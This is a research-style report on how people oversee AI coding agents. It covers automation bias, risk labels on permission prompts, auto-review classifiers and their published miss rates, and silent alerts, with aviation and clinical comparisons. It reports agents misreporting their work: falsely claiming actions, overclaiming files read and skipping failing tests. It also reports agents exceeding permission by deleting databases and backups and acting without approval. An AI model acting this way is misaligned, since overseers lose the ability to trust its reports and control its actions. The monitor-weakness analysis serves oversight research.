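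The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Categories rated more serious tended to be rated less noticeable, with a rank correlation of −0.61. Users considered falsely reported actions both serious and hard to notice. They gave similar ratings to bypassing a security control to get on with a task, which had the highest severity rating, 4.24 out of 5.

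These are opinions about how noticeable the failures are, with only 14 to 17 people rating each category, and nobody measured how often users actually caught them. People may also judge a failure to be more serious because it would be hidden. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than users who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. This comparison also needs care, because users who had experienced a failure without noticing it would put themselves in the second group.

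### The shortcuts developers take

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had several reasons for not examining everything an agent wrote. Agents produce a lot of code, and reading someone else's code is slower than reading one's own. If a developer asks the agent to correct a mistake, the agent may change other parts too, so the developer has to review everything again. The researchers identified four shortcuts developers took, and the experiment and the Reddit posts include examples of how each can fail.

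| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan, which accounts for 11.5% of the failures in the Reddit posts |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct | No test covers refunds, or the agent has marked the failing tests to be skipped |
| Skim the code or the agent's summary | The defect is a single character, as in the class-merging task |
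| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | The developer can't recognise a mistake even when looking at it |

The last shortcut can feel like a proper review. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when the agents agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if both misread an ambiguous request the same way.

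Developers used the shortcuts selectively. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues initially disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping. After returning to the interviews, they concluded that developers were making imperfect but necessary adaptations to get a good enough review.

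### Bias or economy?

Their initial disagreement reflects a wider dispute about why people accept wrong results. One side blames automation bias, a tendency to defer to the machine. Many cases in the experiment with silent defects could meet the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, because participants had access to the requirements, the code and a place to run tests. Most would be cases of weak bias, since the participants never found the contradicting evidence. The five cases where participants produced that evidence and overlooked it are closer to strong bias, though those participants may just have misread the output.

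Stronger evidence of deference comes from outside programming. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some questions and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even when it had misled them.

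*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) concludes that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit, and that accepting wrong answers is not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, they accepted wrong answers equally often whether or not the AI explained itself. In hard mazes, where an explanation saved more work, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI gave one. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more, and so did higher pay for accuracy.

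*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), whose author reviews an agent's changes to a website, makes the same argument about code review. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow review is rational, even for someone who means to be careful.

Automation researchers had a similar argument about "complacency", the older term for monitoring a reliable machine too little. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that the word blames the operator for what may be poor design. Showing that someone looked too rarely also requires a standard for how often they should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes one for a flight simulation. By that standard, people with highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first but improved over time, which doesn't fit the idea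 that they had become complacent.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid half of 450 participants a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%. The increase fits the economic account, which predicts that people respond to incentives, although the experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused it. Even with both, people still accepted most of the faulty advice, perhaps because 20 cents was too little to justify the effort.

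Neither deference nor saving effort fully explains what the programmers did. Someone who simply deferred to the agent would have stopped at the pass result, and only six did. Someone saving effort sensibly would not have run checks that could not reveal the defect, as participants did in 28 tasks. These participants were willing to check but seem to have misjudged what their checks could detect. That favours a third explanation, that they had no easy way to find out whether the report was right. The decisive test was easy to run, but identifying it took knowledge and thought.

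People may also start with the easiest kind of check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated analyses. The analysts began by checking what the tool had done, and examined whether the result made sense only once something looked wrong. When a defect has no visible signs, nothing prompts them to make that second check.

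A good quick check usually depends on knowing the subject. In the fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the lead researcher checked an agent's analysis of leg movements by plotting the left and right front legs together. A walking fly alternates them, so he could see at a glance that something was wrong if one line didn't rise as the other fell. But the plot could not reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confused the two could shift every label by one video frame while the lines still looked right.

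### When accepting a report is reasonable

The economic argument can be made more exact. Let p be the probability that a report is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the fault, L the loss this would prevent, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose one report in ten is wrong, and a five-minute check catches half of the faults. The check is worthwhile only if a missed fault would cause more than 100 minutes of extra work. Accepting the report unchecked is therefore the better policy for a demonstration that the developer will soon discard, but not for a billing function that could overcharge customers for months. If half the reports were wrong, as with the code that first passed the checks in the silent-defect experiment, the threshold would fall to 20 minutes. A check that has no chance of finding the fault isn't worth making, however large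 the loss.

Shaw and Nave accept part of this argument. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) quotes them as saying that deferring to an AI is "not inherently irrational", because a system that is statistically better than the person could improve results. Their figures show accuracy rising 25 points when the assistant is right and falling 15 points when it is wrong. By a rough calculation, having the assistant therefore raises average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. This assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which is reasonable for a quiz but not for software that can delete a database.

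Accepting reports also stops being reasonable when the overseer's estimate of p is out of date. An agent that reports accurately on short tasks may not do so on long ones. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 claimed to have read a service's full source code but had not opened 59 of the 100 files. The agent's record on small repairs would have been a poor reason to trust that report.

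Even for familiar tasks, overseers may have a poor idea of how often reports are wrong. A defect that nobody catches looks like another success, so each report they wrongly accept makes the next one seem safer. Their memories don't correct this very well. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 users to recall a time an agent had failed them, only 36 described a specific failure of the relevant kind. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 found it familiar, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Better agents could make the problem worse in one respect, because people find it harder to stay alert to rare failures, as Passi and Singh point out.

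The person who saves time by accepting a report is often not the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. A developer who skips the refund test saves a few minutes, and a customer loses $40. Skipping the test may be rational for the developer but bad for the company, which has to include the customer's loss in L.

An overseer can estimate p better by thoroughly checking a random sample of accepted reports. If 60 such checks find no faults, the true rate of wrong reports is probably below about 5%. This holds only for similar tasks, and only if the checks would have found the faults. For instance, rerunning the supplied example 60 times would not have revealed the refund defect.

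## What does a "low risk" label tell the person approving an action?

Unlike a completion report, a permission prompt requires the overseer to judge an action before it happens. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned parallel versions of a project. The agent requests permission to delete 14 branches from the team's shared repository, in a prompt labelled "Risk: low". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

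The label could be accurate in several senses and the deletion could still do serious damage.

| What the label leaves open | A sense in which "low" is true | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of what? | The command won't harm the computer | Work that exists nowhere else disappears |
| Risk to whom? | The user has copies of their own branches | A colleague has no copies |
| One action or the whole run? | Any one deletion is unlikely to be a mistake | The agent makes hundreds of similar decisions |
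| Before or after safeguards? | A backup could restore the branches | The backup is out of date, or the agent can delete it too |
| Judged by whom? | The action fits a rule for routine maintenance | Whoever wrote the rule wasn't thinking of shared branches |

"Risk" also combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million have the same expected loss, $1. An agent might label both "low", but a user could easily absorb the first loss and would want insurance against the second.

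### How small risks add up

If each action has a probability p of causing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 0.5% chance of harm sounds low for a single action, but over 200 such actions, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, each action would need a risk of about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

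An agent's actions are rarely independent, because one misunderstanding can affect many of them. The table shows three ways 200 actions could each carry an average risk of 0.5%. All three average one harm per run but distribute the harms very differently.

| How the harms are related | Runs with at least one harm | Average harms in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each action is independent | 63% | 1.6 |
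| The agent misunderstands the task in one run in ten, and each action in that run then has a 5% risk | 10% | 10 |
| In one run in 200, a hidden fault makes every action harmful | 0.5% | 200 |

When errors share a cause, a calculation that assumes they are independent overestimates how often a run goes wrong and underestimates how badly. Other kinds of dependence can make it underestimate how often a run goes wrong. If exactly one file in a folder of 200 is irreplaceable, and nobody knows which, deleting any one file has a 0.5% chance of destroying it, but deleting all 200 is certain to destroy it.

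Harm may also come from a combination of actions. A deleted database can be restored from a backup, and deleting the backup does no immediate damage while the database is intact. An agent that deletes both leaves nothing to restore from, as happened in the Cursor incident described earlier. Labeling each action separately can miss this.

### How agent products decide when to ask

Some products publish definitions of their risk levels. OpenHands' *Security*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, defines four levels and a default policy for each.

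| Level | Meaning | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Reads without changing anything | Listing a folder, searching | Runs without asking |
| Medium | Modifies the user's data | Editing a file, calling an outside service | Runs without asking |
| High | Dangerous | Deleting files, running system commands | Asks |
| Unknown | Not analysed, or impossible to classify | Complex or ambiguous commands | Asks |

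These definitions are clearer than a bare "low", and a separate level for "unknown" keeps an unexamined action from being mistaken for a safe one. But the lowest level is defined only by whether an action changes something, so reading a file of passwords counts as low risk. The medium level is very broad because it includes calls to outside services, which could check the weather or buy something. Another page of the OpenHands documentation defines low-risk actions as "safe operations with minimal security impact", which gives an overseer much less information.

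OpenHands also lets the agent's own model assign the risk level as it writes the command. This takes almost no extra computation, but an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will probably make the same mistake when it labels the command.

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex instead send borderline actions to a separate model. In Claude Code's "auto mode", searches and file reads run without review. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, and the user can inspect them later through version control. Most other actions go to a classifier that allows or blocks them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

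Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing model reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. An action that runs without review has therefore stayed inside the sandbox, but that doesn't mean anyone judged it harmless. The agent can still ruin a file it has permission to edit.

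*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how often review blocks an action, using 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

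Some products also use fixed rules. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, Codex always asks for approval before using a connected tool marked "destructive", even if the tool also has a milder marking. Such a rule is predictable, but it depends on someone having marked the tool correctly.

### When "low" means "permitted"

OpenAI (2026), which describes how the company's own staff use Codex, says that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions automatically, but doesn't define "low-risk". The reviewer can also approve high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation, which is sensible, since people sometimes need to delete a database. But under an early version of its instructions, the reviewer had to mark an action as low or medium risk if the user had approved it after learning of the danger. The user's approval doesn't make the deletion any easier to undo, but a colleague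 who later saw "low" in the log could easily think it was reversible.

A classifier can also identify a danger but wrongly infer that the user agreed to it. This happened in most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its own classifier. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the branch's history.

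Both companies have published error rates for their reviewers.

| Reviewer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | Denied 0.9% |
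| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 9.7% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two products, because the companies used different test cases. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work but also the least precise, because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The person approving an action needs to know whether a "low risk" label describes the risk before or after safeguards. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a run of 200 actions has about an 18% chance of including at least one dangerous action. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 3%. The run could be labelled "low risk" based on the second figure but not the first, and the second figure applies only while the classifier is switched on.

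Even the name of a permission setting can mislead. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool, "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but a user with that setting would reasonably assume, without a prompt, that nothing had happened. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* similarly warns that the code editor's "Manual permissions" setting doesn't prompt for every action.

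### How people answer permission prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about how they handle requests from agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

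Respondents also used rough risk categories of their own. About three quarters checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, yet 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. These answers are consistent only if people assume that "read-only" refers to harmless files. A prompt that describes access to a customer database as read-only and low risk, without mentioning customers, could get approval from someone who would otherwise have refused.

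These are self-reports from volunteers who may care about permissions more than most people do. For actual behaviour, Salerno and colleagues cite the widely repeated figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. It comes from one sentence in Anthropic's article on auto mode, which doesn't say how many users or prompts the figure covers, or over what period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

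We can't tell from either figure whether users are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, and the automatic reviewer in Codex approves about 99%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they object when they have something substantial to judge. But people may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

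A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who stops it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers rejected only six of those it allowed.

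If the testers also rejected 3% of harmless prompts, as users do in practice, their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they were only slightly able to tell dangerous requests from safe ones. But they had little to lose in a test environment, so engineers guarding their own company's systems would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. Even if the true catch rate were several times higher, reviewers would approve many dangerous commands.

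### How people interpret words for probability

"Low risk" is partly a statement about probability, and psychologists and intelligence analysts have long known that people interpret such statements differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence official, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

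Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told 120 people taking cholesterol drugs about possible side effects, either in words or in numbers. European guidelines classed one of these, pancreatitis, as "rare", meaning that it affected fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. People who read the word put their own chance of getting it at 18% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who read the number, which was still far too high.

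Numbers help most when readers can't avoid seeing them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used American intelligence agencies' official terms for probability, in which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. With the words alone, 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning. Putting the range in brackets after the words raised this to 66%. A link to a table of definitions, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, made little difference. A vendor that defines "low" only in its documentation therefore shouldn't expect overseers to know the definition.

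These experiments tested words such as "unlikely" and "rare", but "low risk" is harder to interpret because it also covers severity. Adding a probability would clarify how likely harm is, but not how severe it would be. If an agent writes "0.5%" without any record of how often similar actions caused harm, the prompt looks more precise but is based on no better evidence.

### Deaths among patients rated low risk

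Clinicians have for decades used low, medium and high risk labels to estimate which psychiatric patients might die by suicide. Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016) combined 37 studies that sorted psychiatric patients into higher-risk and lower-risk groups and followed them for an average of about five years. About 5.5% of the higher-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 1.0% of the lower-risk patients. The categories therefore helped predict suicide, but 44% of the patients who died by suicide had been placed in the lower-risk group.

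This happens because the lower-risk group is much larger. It contained roughly four patients for every one rated high risk, which nearly made up for its lower death rate. Similarly, the UK's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health has repeatedly found that clinicians had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent in around four out of five patients who died by suicide. Most patients receive this rating and nearly all of them survive, so it doesn't mean that a patient is in great danger.

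The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose 9,000 actions labelled "low" each have a 0.05% chance of causing harm, and 1,000 labelled "high" each have a 0.5% chance. The labels correctly identify which actions are riskier, since each "high" action is ten times as likely to cause harm. But the low group would still produce 4.5 harms on average, compared with five in the high group. An overseer who reviews only the high-risk actions would therefore miss the actions responsible for nearly half of the expected harm.

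In its 2022 guideline *Self-harm*, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) told clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It advised them to focus instead on what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

The comparison is limited because a patient's future depends on events no clinician can see, whereas an overseer can often check whether a copy exists before approving a deletion. Engineers can also test a classifier on thousands of planted cases, which nobody could do with patients. But NICE's objection to using the category to withhold attention applies well to agents. Where a clinician would ask what a patient needs, an overseer would ask what would make the action safe, such as a fresh backup or narrower access, whichever label it has.

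### Why overseers still need some kind of sorting

Without sorting, an overseer would have to read all 10,000 Codex actions in OpenAI's example, and approving them at 15 seconds each would take almost 42 hours. Approving only the 720 that crossed the sandbox's limits would take three hours. If the overseer has to answer only three, they can spend several minutes on each.

People who face too many prompts also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run anything that began with the word "python", which covers nearly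 everything a program can do. The alternative to an imperfect label may therefore be no checking at all, rather than careful reading.

Anthropic has some evidence that sorting reduces harm. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for more dangerous work, so auto mode might not have caused the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

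Another proposal is to learn what each user would approve. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that agents request more data than anyone can reasonably evaluate. They asked 205 people which data they would share in a range of imagined situations, and trained a model that predicted the answers with 85.1% accuracy. Those participants were stating preferences for a study, but in real use, as Salerno and colleagues point out, people may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. A system trained on those approvals could learn to approve whatever a tired person would. A user's willingness to approve an action also doesn't measure how much harm it could do.

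### What a usable label would say

A prompt about the 14 branches could replace "Risk: low" with a few facts:

> This action would delete 14 branches from the team's shared repository. Three contain work that exists nowhere else, and there is no backup. You asked to clean up old branches but did not name these. Approval covers only this deletion.

This tells the overseer what could be lost, who would lose it, whether anyone could restore it and what the request covered. Most of this information doesn't require a prediction. Ordinary software can compare the branches and look for a backup, so the facts don't have to come from the agent's own model. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, because the practitioners they studied already considered this when deciding.

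If the designer also wants a short label, the label should rate severity separately from permission. When Anthropic graded the flagged sessions, it used one scale for harm and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant a fully reversible change to local files, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Anthropic used these scales for research and not in its prompts, but an overseer would learn far more from "Harm if wrong: 7 of 10. Requested: not explicitly" than from "medium risk".

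The approval prompt should show a probability only if someone has measured it, and should include the harm and the unit. An example is "Users had to restore files after 4 of the last 5,000 deletions of this kind", although this leaves out any losses that nobody noticed. For a long run, the prompt should also show the risk for the whole run, based on how often similar runs have gone wrong. Multiplying up the risk of single actions would assume that their errors are independent. If nobody has assessed the action, the label should be "not assessed". If the agent rated its own action, the prompt should show this, because an overseer has good reason to give that rating less weight than one from a tested classifier or a fixed rule.

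## What does an empty result or the absence of an alert mean?

Often an overseer sees no label or warning. Suppose a company asks an agent to search its shared files for passwords that staff have left in them, and the agent replies, "No passwords found." At least five events could have led to that reply.

| State | In the password search | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and clear | The search covered every file, and none contains a password | Nothing |
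| Checked and missed | The search read a file with a password in it but didn't recognise it | Search again with a better method |
| Not checked | The search skipped a folder | Search that folder |
| The checker failed | The search program crashed before opening a file | Repair it and run it again |
| The result was lost | The search found a password, but the agent received only the end of a long output | Recover the full output |

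If a search for passwords skips a folder or crashes, the overseer knows no more than before about whether those files contain any. It is easy to mistake a broken checker for a working one that has found nothing, as the Texas City operator did with the second high-level alarm.

### How much a silence is worth

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 agent runs contain a fault. An automatic checker examines 70% of the runs, catches 80% of the faults in them, and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. On average, the results would look like this:

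| | Runs | Faulty runs | Alerts | Silent runs | Silent runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 700 | 70 | 87.5 | 612.5 | 14 (2.3%) |
| Not checked | 300 | 30 | 0 | 300 | 30 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 87.5 | 912.5 | 44 (4.8%) |

When an overseer sees only a blank screen, the chance that the run is faulty is 4.8%. If the checker skipped the run, the chance is 10%, more than four times that of a silent run it examined. This 10% matches the fault rate across all runs, so the absence of an alert on a skipped run provides no information.

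It would therefore help an overseer to know which runs the checker skipped. An overseer with time to review 300 silent runs could choose the skipped ones, which contain 30 faults, compared with about 14 in a random selection of the same size.

In general, let π be the share of runs that are faulty, c the checker's coverage, h its hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. The chance that a silent run is faulty is then

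π(1 − ch) / [π(1 − ch) + (1 − π)(1 − cf)].

A very accurate checker can't make up for low coverage. If the checker in the example caught every fault in the runs it examined, 3.3% of silent runs would still be faulty, because of the 30 faults in runs it didn't examine. Examining every run with the existing, less accurate checker would lower the figure to 2.3%.

This calculation assumes that skipped runs are no more likely to be faulty than the others, which may be optimistic because a checker might run out of time on the longest and most complicated runs. If 60 of the 100 faults were in the skipped runs, 20% of those runs and 7.3% of all silent runs would be faulty. The overseer also may not know the coverage, because agents often don't mention unread files in their reports and some software displays a skipped check as a success.

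### Compliance and reliance

People can respond differently to an alert and to its absence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls these responses compliance and reliance. A later paper by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while there is no alert.

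In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are right, and reliance on how often silence is. In the example, 64% of alerts point to a real fault and 95.2% of silent runs are sound. Making the checker less sensitive usually raises the first figure but lowers the second. If it caught only 50% of faults but raised false alarms on only 1% of sound runs, 85% of alerts would be real, but 6.8% of silent runs would be faulty. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that poorly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm users or miss critical failures.

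*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how an automated aid's false alarms and misses affect the people using it. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went outside its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help. The other three groups had an aid that spoke in a synthesised voice when it detected a failure, and the researchers told these students in advance which kind of error, if any, to expect from it.

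| Aid | Alarms that were real | Silences that hid a failure | Average response time to real alarms | Correct silences that students accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.41 seconds | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 0 of 8 | 1.69 seconds | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 32 of 72 | 0.37 seconds | 82% |

Students whose aid missed failures still responded quickly to its alarms (compliance), but they were less willing to assume all was well when it was silent (reliance). Students whose aid gave false alarms were about four times slower to respond to real alarms than students with a perfect aid. They were also slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds to notice the same failures.

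False alarms seemed to reduce reliance too, even though the aid never missed a failure and students could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. They were probably still watching it, because they tracked the ball badly even before any alarm. Their average error was 243, compared with 98 in the unaided group and 131 in the perfect-aid group. In an earlier study of simulated drone flights, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention back to the gauges.

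Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system. But the students with the false-alarm-prone aid also heard many more alarms than the other groups, and the sound alone could have distracted them. Students with the miss-prone aid also tracked poorly. Their average error was 182, compared with 243 for the false-alarm group, and that difference could be due to chance.

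Students with the miss-prone aid accepted its silence in only 5% of the trials where it had missed a failure. This is weak evidence that people who supervise agents would do as well. The students knew that their aid missed failures, 44% of its silences were wrong, and they learned after every trial whether they had responded correctly. In the earlier example, fewer than one in 20 of the checker's silences is wrong, and the overseer may never find out which ones.

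### No light means normal

Airliner designers often follow the principle that no light means normal, which pilots call the dark cockpit. A system's button stays unlit while the system is working in its usual setting and lights up when there is a fault or someone has changed the setting. A single light then stands out, and a pilot can check dozens of systems at a glance. In the control room at Three Mile Island, dozens of alarms were always lit, so a single new one would not stand out in this way.

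An unlit warning light rules out a fault only if that fault reliably turns the light on. The lamp and the sensor have to work, and the designers must have provided a warning for that fault under the conditions in which it occurs. Cockpits have a switch that turns on all the warning lights at once, but it tests only the lamps.

On Air France flight 447, a warning stopped because the data behind it had become invalid. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes how the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot who took over raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

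The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped. By then the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was over 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to work properly. To avoid spurious warnings, the designers had made the software reject the sensors' readings whenever all three airspeed measurements fell below 60 knots. The stall had pushed the measured speeds that low, so the software had no valid angle and gave no warning.

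This reversed the feedback the pilots received. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The warning stopped when he raised the nose. BEA found that on at least two occasions he apparently reacted to the returning warning by raising the nose.

The silence doesn't explain why the crew lost control, because they never mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded. They may have missed it among the other sounds or doubted it. The BEA notes that crews in earlier incidents tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as spurious, an example of low compliance. The captain returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning stopped, and its repeated starts and stops probably confused him. But the investigators thought it was "doubtless already too late" to recover, and all 228 people on board died.

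An earlier silence of the stall warning may have mattered more. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded only briefly, although the copilot's inputs should have kept it going for several seconds. Some of the measured speeds had temporarily dropped below 60 knots. BEA asked the European regulator to review how the warning works at very low speeds.

The flight director in the same cockpit, a pair of bars that show a pilot how to steer, followed a different convention. The bars disappeared when their data was invalid and reappeared when conditions allowed. A missing bar therefore meant "no valid guidance", whereas a silent stall warning could mean either "no stall" or "no valid data". BEA thought the bars' reappearance made them more believable, but they were showing a nose-up command shortly before the long stall warning began. It isn't certain that the copilot followed them.

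The aircraft's computers had also detected a problem with the speed measurements, and some of their monitoring was designed to detect blocked probes. But the crew saw messages only about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings but didn't connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. It was as if the checker in the password search had worked but its most useful result had not been reported.

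A controller's screen in Dakar, Senegal, showed the flight continuing normally because the system was displaying a virtual aircraft moving along the flight plan the controller had entered. The real aircraft had tried three times to connect to the system that would have transmitted its position, but each attempt had failed, so Dakar had no position data to check. A simulation later showed that, with a connection, the aircraft's loss of altitude would have triggered an alert on the controller's screen.

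The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14 a.m. Universal Time. At 2:47, the Dakar controller told a colleague in Cape Verde when it was due to leave Dakar's area. Radio links often failed in that region, so the lack of contact was weak evidence of trouble. At 6:05, controllers were still asking one another whether anyone had heard from the flight.

### When an AI wrongly finds nothing

The most detailed evidence on how people respond when an AI wrongly finds nothing comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) used an online survey to describe hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, and asked 259 American clinicians how they would treat them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease called COPD, any combination of these, or none. Each condition had its own standard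 treatment.

The clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with an AI that rated each condition from "unlikely" to "likely". The AI showed all its ratings to one randomly chosen group. For the other group, it withheld the wrong ratings and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The researchers also withheld a few correct ratings, since a real system couldn't identify its errors perfectly. They then compared decisions about the conditions whose ratings the AI would have withheld.

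| | Correct treatment decisions | Conditions left untreated | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong ratings shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Ratings withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

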